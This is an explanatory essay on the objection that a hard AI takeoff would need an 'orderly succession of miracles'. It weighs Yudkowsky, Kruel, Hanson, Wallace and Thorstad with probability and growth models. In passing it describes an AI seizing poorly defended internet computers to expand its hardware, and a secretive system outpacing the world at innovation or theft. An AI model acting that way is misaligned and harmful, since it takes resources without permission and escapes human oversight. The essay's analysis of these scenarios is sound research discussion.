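# The "orderly succession of miracles" objection to hard takeoff, and what evolution says about sudden gains in intelligence

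## What hard takeoff means and what the objection says

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to vastly superhuman AI within minutes to months. People also call it "foom", an invented sound effect for something shooting upward. A soft takeoff is the same rise over years or decades. The distinction matters largely because governments and researchers could notice and correct a problem with an AI over thirty years, but probably not over a weekend.

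One objection to hard takeoff is that it would require an "orderly succession of miracles", meaning many unlikely breakthroughs, one soon after another. These critics also argue that evolution never produced a comparable jump in intelligence, despite an enormous number of parallel trials.

The idea of a hard takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

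### Feedback, speed and overhang

Good's loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Writing a successor from scratch counts, even if the AI never edits its own running code. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay by a sceptic, describes the basic step. If people build an AI slightly better than they are at designing AI, it should be able to design something better than itself, and so should its successor. People dispute whether this follows, because a better designer also has a harder target to beat. The loop speeds up only if the gain in skill outweighs the added difficulty.

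In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad splits the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity (for him, the general intelligence of artificial agents), a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will bring a discontinuity in human history. Hard takeoff also requires these changes to happen quickly. If an AI improved itself faster and faster for forty years and transformed the world by the end of that period, the takeoff would still have been soft.

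A hard takeoff can also be smooth, because a smooth curve can be very steep. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Alexander is discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AIs that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them. Davidson predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. People have tended to call this scenario "slow", but its last stretch is close to the boundary of a hard takeoff. Smooth AI progress is therefore weaker evidence against a hard takeoff than it seems.

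The classic defence of hard takeoff is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, relies most on recursion, in which a system uses its improvements to improve itself further. He expects the gains in such a system either to dwindle or to accelerate rapidly, and he thinks only a very narrow range of conditions would produce gradual improvement. He also lists sources of sudden gain that don't need recursion. The most important of these for the objection is overhang, an unused resource, such as spare computing power, that one further change can suddenly release.

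Yudkowsky's example is an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. Then it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. He allows that ten thousand times the computing power might make its progress only ten times faster. That would cut the fifty years to five, a large gain but still far from a hard takeoff. The rest of the speedup has to come from feedback. Each later improvement runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, so it does more to bring about the next. He compares the AI to a pile of uranium, which can go from inert to critical when someone adds more uranium.

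He suspected a subtler overhang in the speed of chips. In 2008 an ordinary processor ran through two billion cycles a second, whereas a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. If programmers lacked only the right way to make their fast machines think, finding it would bring high-grade thought to computer speed almost at once. The speed-up can't be predicted from the ratio of twenty million to one, because a clock cycle and a neuron's firing do very different amounts of work. But the objection concerns how long the gains would take to arrive, and when the resource is already there, one discovery can do what would otherwise take a long series of them.

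Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this. He doubted that mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff with so many bottlenecks and windfalls. A commenter named Phil answered that someone who cannot predict quantitatively cannot justify allowing an hour or a day while ruling out six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is different from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but it helps him only if the range of conditions that would produce a gentle takeoff is small, which his critics deny.

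Phil also questioned whether a takeoff would come without warning. Yudkowsky expected the real runaway to begin once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject, but an AI approaching that level would presumably do other remarkable things first, perhaps for years. Some defenders do expect takeoff to be surprising as well as fast. In *Foom & Doom 1*, for example, Steven Byrnes predicts a sharp, localised takeoff in a world that has not prepared for it. But even a takeoff that everyone expected could finish within a month.

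### The objection as three claims

An "orderly succession of miracles" requires several breakthroughs, each improbable (the loose sense of "miracle" here) and each arriving soon after the one before. If the breakthroughs are ordinary, the work is a long engineering project that a fast enough engineer might finish quickly. Miraculous breakthroughs that come decades apart lead to a soft takeoff, or none.

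Critics support this picture with claims about evolution and about the physical medium of thought. Either set of claims could be wrong even if the other is right, and defenders of hard takeoff answer the two differently.

The succession objection proper is that hard takeoff needs many unlikely breakthroughs, one after another and without long delays. This counts against hard takeoff only if every breakthrough is necessary, each is improbable even for the AI that attempts it, and success at one does little to raise the odds of the next. The probability of completing the whole sequence then falls with each additional step.

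The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar argument. He says minds are like cities, with many interdependent parts, so they improve best gradually and no grand theory will improve everything at once. Luke Muehlhauser quotes him in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with replies, and answers that no grand theory is necessary, because an AI that can be copied and run at high speed could improve itself in dozens or thousands of ways. This answers Hanson's point but is partly open to the succession objection, because thousands of improvements are also a succession. The reply works if the improvements are individually unremarkable and if an AI that fails at one can turn to another. The outcome is then disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough.

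Byrnes holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and he cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. If he is right, hard takeoff depends on one difficult step, and most of the steps after it are easy.

A more recent defence of hard takeoff doesn't depend on any great discovery. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI software is already improving faster than the research effort behind it needs to grow. An AI that fully automated the research could therefore produce dramatically better systems within months, even on a fixed stock of computers. The paper examines two main obstacles: a fixed stock of computers can run only so many experiments at once, and each new generation could take months to train. Because these are delays rather than miracles, they bear on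 whether the succession would be orderly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives delay even more importance. In its analysis, the most explosive kind of growth is impossible unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. A critic could therefore argue against a takeoff within months on the basis of delays alone, without claiming that it would require miracles.

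The evolutionary record argument says that if sudden gains in intelligence were easy to find, evolution would have found them through its many parallel trials, yet its record shows no comparable jump. An earlier, cruder version appears in Muehlhauser's collection, where a technologist named Rodgers compares the singularity to extraterrestrial life and says that if it were there, we would have seen it by now. The full reply is "Not true," and neither man gives a reason.

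The serious version of the objection depends on three assumptions. The first is that natural selection would probably have kept any large gain in intelligence that appeared, even though a bigger brain needs more food. The second is that searching by mutation and selection resembles searching by deliberate design closely enough that a failure in one predicts a failure in the other. The third is that the evolutionary record contains no jump in intelligence, but what humans have achieved compared with other apes seems to count against this.

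Critics disagree about how to account for humans. *The Curve of Capability*, an essay posted under the name rwallace, concedes that the rise of humans was a foom but argues that it was the only one possible, because apes had highly developed brains that lacked a single capacity. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the essay gave no support for the claim that this was the only such jump. The burden of proof seems to lie with rwallace, since one observed jump is, if anything, weak evidence that there are more.

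Yudkowsky's main reply to arguments from the evolutionary record is *Surprised by Brains*, a fictional dialogue in which a Believer and a Skeptic discuss what brains might do. The Skeptic judges what is possible by what evolution has done. He finds it absurd to measure progress in days, when a millennium contains 365,242 of them, and asks how brains could build complex machinery without access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. His reasoning is sensible given what he has seen, but his conclusion is wrong. The story shows that the record of one process can be a poor guide to a new one. However, Yudkowsky chose a case whose outcome he already knew, and the story cannot show that self-improving AI is new in the way brains were.

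**An optimised substrate.** The last claim is that a substrate that is already well optimised would not yield rapid growth in intelligence. The substrate is the physical medium that does the computing, such as neurons or silicon chips. A critic can mean two different things by this claim.

Living tissue may itself be an excellent substrate for intelligence, in which case its history tests whether a good substrate is enough for rapid growth. Cells repair and copy themselves and run on very little power, and selection has been refining them for billions of years. Intelligence still grew slowly in living tissue, so a good chip alone is no reason to expect rapid growth either. This counts against hard takeoff only if whatever held tissue back would also hold back an AI. Defenders of hard takeoff answer that an animal can neither redesign its brain nor add to it at will, whereas an AI might do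 both. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares the growth of hominid brains, about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But he thinks extra hardware may bring far less than a proportional gain, so the defenders' reply depends mostly on the AI's ability to redesign itself.

The other possibility is that an optimised substrate leaves little to gain, just as an engine near its thermodynamic limit cannot double its efficiency. For this to count against a hard takeoff, the limit would have to apply to both the hardware and software of the first human-level AI, and be only a little above human ability. Showing that the brain is efficient would not be enough, because a data centre can be much larger than a brain and draw far more power.

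A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* offered a software version of this argument in 2008. He guessed that an AI's core program would be small and that its human makers would already have optimised it well. The mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned connections, which the AI might be hardly better at reorganising than people are at reorganising their own brains. This describes later neural networks well. He concluded only that such an AI would fail to improve itself, and allowed that it might still build a better successor.

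Defenders of hard takeoff reply that hardware could be much faster than the brain. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky estimates that a neuron gives off about a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the theoretical minimum for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He infers that a brain a million times faster should be physically possible. If he is right, the argument from a ceiling is much weaker.

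The argument from the history of tissue is also weaker whether neurons are wasteful or efficient. If they are that wasteful, tissue was never the well-optimised medium that the test requires. If they are close to their limits, the lack of room for improvement might itself explain why intelligence grew so slowly, and the slow growth would then be weak evidence about a medium with room to improve. A critic can avoid both problems by specifying what tissue is optimised for. For instance, it might be very good at using little energy and repairing itself, and still leave a great deal to gain from a better arrangement of the same cells.

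## How unlikely a chain of necessary steps is

The succession objection draws its force from a rule of probability. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chance of completing a chain of necessary steps shrinks quickly as the chain gets longer. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all ten is 35%. At 50% each, it is about one in a thousand. A critic who thinks hard takeoff needs ten breakthroughs can therefore consider each one fairly likely and still doubt that all ten will happen.

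Defenders of hard takeoff can dispute whether each step is necessary and how likely it is once the earlier ones have happened, but they cannot dispute the rule itself, because it holds for any events.

### Kruel's list of premises

Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu, applied the rule to hard takeoff in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* He was answering Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of AI. They had argued that an intelligence explosion, like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, can come about by many paths, and that people tend to underestimate how likely that makes such events.

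Kruel replied that the paths may all share unstated requirements. Mary might go to the supermarket because she is hungry, because she is thirsty or because she needs a coffee machine, and any one of these reasons is enough. But she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. A commenter objected that the choice in Kruel's title is a false one, because anyone can rewrite such a claim in either form. That is logically correct, but however the claim is written, it can be no more probable than the shared requirements all being met.

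In a later post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel named the requirements he had in mind. He listed five premises, in which "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of ability that a person has:

1. Fast recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is what happens by default when people create AGI.
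5. People will develop AGI quickly.

He wrote that the probability of foom is the probability that all five are true, but he did not assign a probability to any of them. He also added two conditions that don't appear in his formula: that running a simple algorithm fast is enough to outsmart and overpower humanity, and that the AI can make or acquire the resources it needs.

One reason for his doubt is that something physically possible can be far from feasible. He gives the example of antimatter, half a gram of which would match the Hiroshima bomb but would take two billion years to produce. He also doubts that thinking faster brings discoveries in proportion. Speeding up the whole of Babylonian civilisation would bring some insights sooner, but many insights depend on experiments that nobody can hurry.

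A commenter named gwern objected that the list counts the same doubts twice. Anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so the third premise already contains the first two. Suppose a critic judges the third premise 50% likely, with every doubt taken into account. Multiplying by 80% and 90% for the other two premises gives 36%, which counts their doubts again. Kruel conceded the point and explained that he had wanted to show that the risk is less likely than its mere logical or physical possibility. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the third premise improbable.

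Another commenter pointed out that the last two premises aren't necessary. A hard takeoff could happen without being the default outcome, and it could follow a very slow approach to human-level AI, even one lasting a thousand years.

The remaining conditions are that fast recursive self-improvement is feasible and that somebody builds an AI that does it. The first nearly restates the question, so there is very little left to multiply with the product rule. Kruel's doubts about experiments and diminishing returns still stand, but they concern only one condition, and a critic has to argue for them directly. They also describe standing facts about the world, whereas the succession objection requires breakthroughs that happen one after another, and Kruel never lists any.

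Overlap this complete is unusual, but steps often share a cause, and then success at one makes the others more likely. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be tractable, with each of ten steps having a 90% chance of success, or intractable, with each having a 10% chance. The chance of completing all ten steps is about 17%, because there is a 50% chance that the research is tractable and, if it is, a 35% chance that every step succeeds. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, so treating the steps as independent would give a figure of only one in a thousand. A single success would raise the chance of the next from 50% to 82%.

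Muehlhauser and Salamon's point about many paths is a separate reply. If a step has n independent routes, each with probability p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With three routes at 50% each, that chance is 87.5%. If ten steps each have three such routes, the chance that all ten succeed is 26%, compared with 0.1% if each step has only one.

This reply partly works against Kruel, because his first four premises all concern recursive self-improvement. A commenter on *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* reminded him that Yudkowsky had described other ways to a sudden gain, such as a large overhang of hardware or a few crucial optimisations. But the formula assumes that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. If extra intelligence brings steeply diminishing returns just above the human level, as Kruel suspected it might, all the routes fail together, and having three is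 no better than having one. Listing routes can also make an outcome look too likely, just as listing steps can make it look too unlikely. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance only because that sounds modest, the chance that at least one succeeds still comes to about 65%.

### What happens when someone adds a step

The physicist Michael Nielsen used the product rule for a different purpose in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He started from a sequence outlined in 1993 by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge. In this sequence, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans, within a hundred years in Nielsen's version (A). Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence (B). The world then changes beyond recognition (C). Nielsen asked what probabilities a reasonable person could assign to these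 events, given how little anyone understood about intelligence.

He allowed anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for A, the same for B given A, and 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B. The product ranges from 0.2% to just over 70%. With narrower ranges, for people with moderate views, he got roughly 1% to 50%. He concluded that anyone who dismisses the singularity outright needs a deep argument for doing so. Only his middle factor, B given A, bears on hard takeoff, and a range as wide as 0.1 to 0.9 mostly reflects that nobody knew the probability.

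One of Nielsen's commenters proposed an extra step between B and C, in which the new intelligences would have to care about the physical world rather than retreat into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen answered that this changes nothing, because the two new factors multiply to give the old probability of C given B. The algebra is right, but the commenter replied that someone estimating as Nielsen does would give each new factor a range of 0.2 to 0.9. Their product would then range from 0.04 to 0.81, and the bottom of the overall range would drop from 0.2% to 0.04% without any new evidence about computers.

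Splitting a claim into more premises can lower even very confident estimates. Gwern imagined a cautious person who never goes above 99% for any premise. Two premises then have a joint probability of at most 98%, and splitting each into three lowers the maximum to 94%. Kruel quotes Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, as saying that people can rephrase any prediction to sound like the product of indefinitely many conditions. Karnofsky still thought the Singularity Institute's plans depended on a great many questionable ones. A commenter on Kruel's earlier post listed only four conditions for dangerous self-improvement and gave three of them at least 98% each.

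Yudkowsky named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later article on an explanatory website, breaks the market estimate down into perhaps an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention.

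Yudkowsky finds three errors in reasoning of this kind. First, people estimate the chances of later stages from what they believe now, instead of assuming that the earlier stages have already succeeded. He thinks this is hard even for those who know the rule, because people revise their estimates less for an imagined surprise than for a real one. Second, they forget that some stages may be optional. Arbital notes that Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never happened. Third, people favour middling probabilities, and multiplying enough of them makes any outcome look nearly impossible.

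Trump's win alone does not prove that 2% was a bad forecast, because unlikely things happen, and Yudkowsky allows that a low figure might not have been crazy. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, though it comes from a single election. Some readers disliked the word "fallacy", which makes it easy to dismiss a multi-step estimate without finding anything wrong with it. One forecaster from the Good Judgment Project tournament recalled that its top forecasters routinely broke questions into stages. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way therefore seems too strong, and someone worried about the three errors can check for them instead.

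In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates the danger from AI using a chain of premises. He warns that a general reluctance to give any premise a very high probability will lower the overall probability as premises accumulate. The catastrophe could also happen if some of his premises are false, so he treats his estimates as lower bounds.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the most careful attempt to defend a long chain. They estimate the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, rather than the chance of a hard takeoff, but the method is the same. They multiply ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and get 0.4%. They admit that a framework like this is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they try to show that they have avoided the usual mistakes.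 For instance, their 46% chance that the world expands chip and electricity production fast enough assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and they would have put it substantially lower without that assumption.

For other steps, they became more pessimistic when they assumed earlier steps had succeeded. They argue that if AGI were in sight, governments would be more likely to regulate it and rival powers more likely to go to war over it, so they give only a 70% chance of avoiding each derailment. Here one success makes two later ones less likely, whereas defenders of hard takeoff tend to assume that shared causes help. The defenders therefore need to show, for each step, whether earlier success makes it more or less likely.

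Five of the ten steps consist of avoiding a derailment: regulation, a slowdown prompted by AI, war, pandemic or depression. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding all five at 38%. Most of these derailments would delay AGI rather than prevent it, and they expect substantially better odds after 2043, so their 0.4% is largely a judgement about whether AGI will arrive by that date. Hard takeoff has a much tighter deadline, and how much this lowers its odds depends on how many attempts at each step are possible in the time available.

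### Steps that an AI can retry

A critic who multiplies one small probability per step assumes that each step gets a single attempt. Suppose that any one attempt at a breakthrough has a 1% chance of success. With one attempt each, the chance of ten breakthroughs in a row is one in a hundred billion billion, which is small enough to call a miracle. If each step instead allows up to 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success at a given step is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, and the chance of completing all ten steps is 94%.

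The attempts take time. At 1% each, a success takes a hundred attempts on average, so ten successes take about a thousand. If the AI makes them one after another and each lasts a day, the sequence takes 2.7 years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff. If each lasts an hour, it takes 42 days. The average time for other cases, still with ten steps and one attempt at a time, is as follows:

| Chance of success per attempt | An hour per attempt | A day per attempt | A month per attempt |
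|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 days | 100 days | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 | 42 days | 2.7 years | 83 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 years | 27 years | 830 years |

The successes would also be fairly orderly, without further luck. In the 1% case, the whole sequence would need more than 1,500 attempts only about 7% of the time, and a single step would use up its 500 attempts less than 1% of the time.

Running attempts in parallel shortens the sequence further. An AI that could make a hundred at once would get through the ten steps in about sixteen rounds, or sixteen days at a day each. It would need a hundred times the equipment to do so, which a fixed stock of computers may not allow. (What evolution's parallel trials imply about retries is a separate matter.)

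Retries may be harder than the example suggests. The AI has to recognise a success, and a failure must not wreck the AI itself. The odds also have to stay at 1% through all ten steps, but later improvements may be harder to find. An AI that spends an hour testing whether a piece of code runs faster meets the first two conditions well. If it must train a large model for a month to find out whether an idea works, the last column of the table applies.

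A harder problem for the defenders is that a 1% chance can mean two different things. Each attempt might have an independent 1% chance of success, as in the table, or there might be doubt about whether the step can be done at all. Suppose there is an even chance that the step is impossible, and otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The first attempt still has a 1% chance, but 500 attempts have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success, and more attempts barely help. With ten steps like that, each with its own independent chance of being impossible, the chance of completing them all falls back to about one in a thousand.

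Being able to retry easily doesn't overcome this version of the objection, and Kruel's doubts fit it better than they fit his own list. If new ideas depend on a conceptual revolution that no amount of searching in the AI's current framework will reach, the five-hundredth attempt will fail like the first. But to show that hard takeoff would take a miracle, the critic then needs several separate things that might be impossible. If all ten doubts depend on one fact, such as whether intelligence pays steeply diminishing returns, then either all ten steps are possible or none are, and the chance of completing them is about 50%. Kruel offers one or two doubts of this sort, which is enough to make hard takeoff seriously uncertain but far from enough to make it a miracle.

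If the steps are merely improbable and attempts are easy to repeat, the AI will very probably complete them sooner or later, and the objection is more about how quickly it can do so than whether it can. The time per attempt then matters most, much as the time per trip around the feedback loop is pivotal in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the 1% example, an AI making its thousand attempts one at a time would have to finish each in a little over four hours to be done within six months.

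## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

The waiting times worked out above for ten breakthroughs assume that every step is as hard as the last and that the AI never gets faster. Neither assumption suits a machine that improves itself. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten improvements then take just under two years, and the tenth takes about seventeen hours. If each one instead takes 50% longer than the one before, ten of them take 113 years. The outcome in both cases depends on the returns to improvement, meaning how much further progress a given gain in capability produces, rather than on luck. A defender of hard takeoff who can show that these returns are high enough therefore doesn't need to assume a run of luck.

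### Constant effort and reinvested effort

Yudkowsky's argument about returns in *Hard Takeoff* uses the example of a bond. An investor who spends the interest gets the same payment every year, so the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets payments that grow with the holding:

dy/dt = my

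Here dy/dt is the speed at which y grows. The solution is y = e^(mt), which is compound interest.

Yudkowsky thought the history of intelligence had mostly resembled the first investor. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on hominid brains, and the better brains did not make natural selection any better at designing brains. Later, human brains of roughly constant ability added to a growing stock of knowledge. An AI that rewrites its own methods would be reinvesting, so he expected it to either fizzle or explode, with gradual growth possible only if the returns happened to diminish at exactly the right rate. Chips had improved exponentially while people designed them, and he thought it would be very odd if they kept to the same curve once the improving computers were doing the research.

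One commenter called this a false dichotomy. In dy/dt = my, m can take any value, and no line separates slow from fast. If m is 0.02 a year, y doubles every 35 years. At 0.7 it doubles every year, and at 7 it doubles about every five weeks. The commenter is right about that equation, which always gives steady exponential growth. To get fizzling and exploding, the equation needs a second number:

dy/dt = k·y^r

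Doubling y now multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^r. Starting from y = 1, the solution is y = e^(kt) when r is exactly 1, and otherwise

y = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the doublings get slower. If r is above 1, they get faster, and so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The curve then climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at t = 1/((r − 1)k). With k set at 1 per year, the cases look like this:

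| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Thousandfold gain | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 14 months | 61 years | none |
| 0.9 | 8.6 months | 9.2 months | 10 years | none |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | none |
| 1.1 | 8.0 months | 7.5 months | 5 years | at 10 years |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 5 months | 1.9 years | at 2 years |

A takeoff only involves a finite amount of growth, so a fairly wide range of returns gives a fairly gentle rise. Over a thousandfold gain, for example, r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 differ by a factor of two. If growth could go on forever, r would have to be as close to 1 as Yudkowsky thought.

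The speed k matters as much as r. Multiplying k by ten divides every time in the table by ten. With r at 0.5, an AI that began by doubling its capability in two and a half days would gain a thousandfold within six months, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. With r at 1.5 and k at 0.1, the same gain takes nineteen years. Growth that explodes in the mathematical sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff.

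### Wallace's general rule

Russell Wallace, who posted *The Curve of Capability* in 2010 as rwallace, argued that, as a general rule, each gain in capability requires doubling the resources. In the late 1980s he added half a megabyte of memory to his Amiga computer, and some twenty years later he added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, but each doubled the computer's memory, and the benefit was about the same. A chess program gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles. A programmer can write something noticeably better in two years than in one, but one day more than a year makes no noticeable difference. Wallace found the same pattern in rockets and in animal brains, with the rise of humans as the one exception.

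When a reader asked why the rule should hold, he sketched two reasons and admitted he had no rigorous model. The first is that search is hard. Many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, as with a combination lock, where each extra digit multiplies the possibilities by ten. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for a large class of such problems, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP. If improving an AI is a search of this kind, each further step takes a multiple of the work the last one took.

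His second reason is Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the work. If a task makes up 5% of the work, even an infinitely fast method for it makes the whole job only about 5% faster, because the other 95% still has to be done. A new algorithm can therefore excite specialists but barely speed up the whole job.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because P ≠ NP concerns the hardest cases, and an AI improving itself may never have to solve those. Yudkowsky had also suggested in *Hard Takeoff* that how hard a gain is to achieve depends on the searcher. A program that searches raw chess moves needs exponentially more computing power to keep rising in the rankings, whereas people seem to improve steadily with steady study, because they search for regularities in the game. A self-improving AI would be trying to make itself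 search for regularities too.

Several commenters attacked the second reason. One pointed to RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers published in 1977 as a factoring challenge. Estimates of the time needed ran to at least hundreds of years, even allowing for faster computers, but better algorithms helped a team factor it in 1994. An applied mathematician said that his field was full of breakthroughs that sped up most of a problem rather than 5% of it. Wallace answered that every such problem is 5% of some larger one. The mathematician called this a moving goalpost, and he was right, because if there is always a larger problem, no breakthrough can count against the rule.

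Amdahl's law does limit the speedup when the job is fixed, such as building the next AI. If an AI does 95% of that work almost instantly and people do the other 5% at their old pace, the whole job goes at most twenty times faster. That would severely limit an explosion, but a year's work would still take only about eighteen days.

A different commenter noticed that Wallace's rule could mean either that each doubling of resources adds a fixed amount of capability or that it raises capability by a fixed percentage. Wallace chose the second, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. He gave chip design as perhaps the clearest example, where repeated doublings of input produced repeated doublings of output.

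This clarification undermines most of his case. A straight line on such a graph means that output is a power of accumulated input. If the output becomes the input, the result is dy/dt = k·y^r, where r is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1.5, the line is still straight, but y reaches infinity in finite time. Wallace's rule is therefore compatible with a foom unless the slope is 1 or less, which his examples don't establish.

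Wallace said that if he was wrong, people should be able to produce sustained, faster-than-exponential improvement wherever a technology already helped to improve itself. His examples of such technologies were programming tools, chip design and Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, and he knew of no case of such improvement. A clear case would count heavily against him, but the lack of one in 2010 counted only a little in his favour, because people were still doing most of the work in all these fields and the feedback was weak.

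### Single insights and slowing growth

Hanson thinks no grand theory will improve a whole mind at once, so he also doubts that any one discovery could set off a takeoff. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he attacks the idea of a "local" explosion, comparing it to the plot of a super-villain comic. In this scenario, a small team finds a powerful new design for AI and keeps it secret. Within days to months, its system is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world put together.

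Hanson gives fifteen reasons against it, several of which concern insight. He says that in sixty years of AI research, the choice of overall architecture had made only a modest difference, and new architectures were becoming rarer. Progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which might suggest a single quality that an AI could raise, but he thinks the same pattern would appear if every task drew on many separate modules.

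A reader complained that the works cited in the passage don't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. The claim about architecture also looks weaker now, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. But its inventors published it and their rivals soon adopted it, which fits Hanson's doubt that one team could keep a decisive idea to itself.

Hanson's view still allows for thousands of small improvements, if there are enough researchers to make them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A workforce of that size could attempt many small improvements at once. Hanson's argument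 is therefore better evidence against a takeoff by one small, secretive team than against rapid takeoff in general.

Hanson also argues from the general history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he says that three things are each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, because an ability to self-improve would make progress fast. If so, their shared cause makes the combination less rare than it looks.

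Thorstad questions the growth rates in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such large claims start out improbable and need correspondingly strong evidence. He adds that similar curves have misled people before. A well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed and the population is now a little over eight billion.

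Thorstad's main reason to expect progress to slow is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at their old pace only because research effort increased enormously. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones won't remove it.

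But the chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. If productivity fell eighteenfold and the pace held, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or more than twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output. Ideas did get much harder to find, but a process that could turn its own output back into research effort at that rate would still accelerate. Whether it could is uncertain, because chip research also used factories, equipment and money, which better chips don't supply by themselves.

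Thorstad also gives reasons that don't depend on research productivity. He applies Amdahl's law to self-improvement. If nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole can go at most ten times faster. Hardware has physical limits too, and transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

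In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to be careful with that last finding. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in strength, and it is unclear which scale is more natural. Thorstad could fairly answer that changing the scale doesn't make an AI any better at designing AI, which is the ability defenders need to measure.

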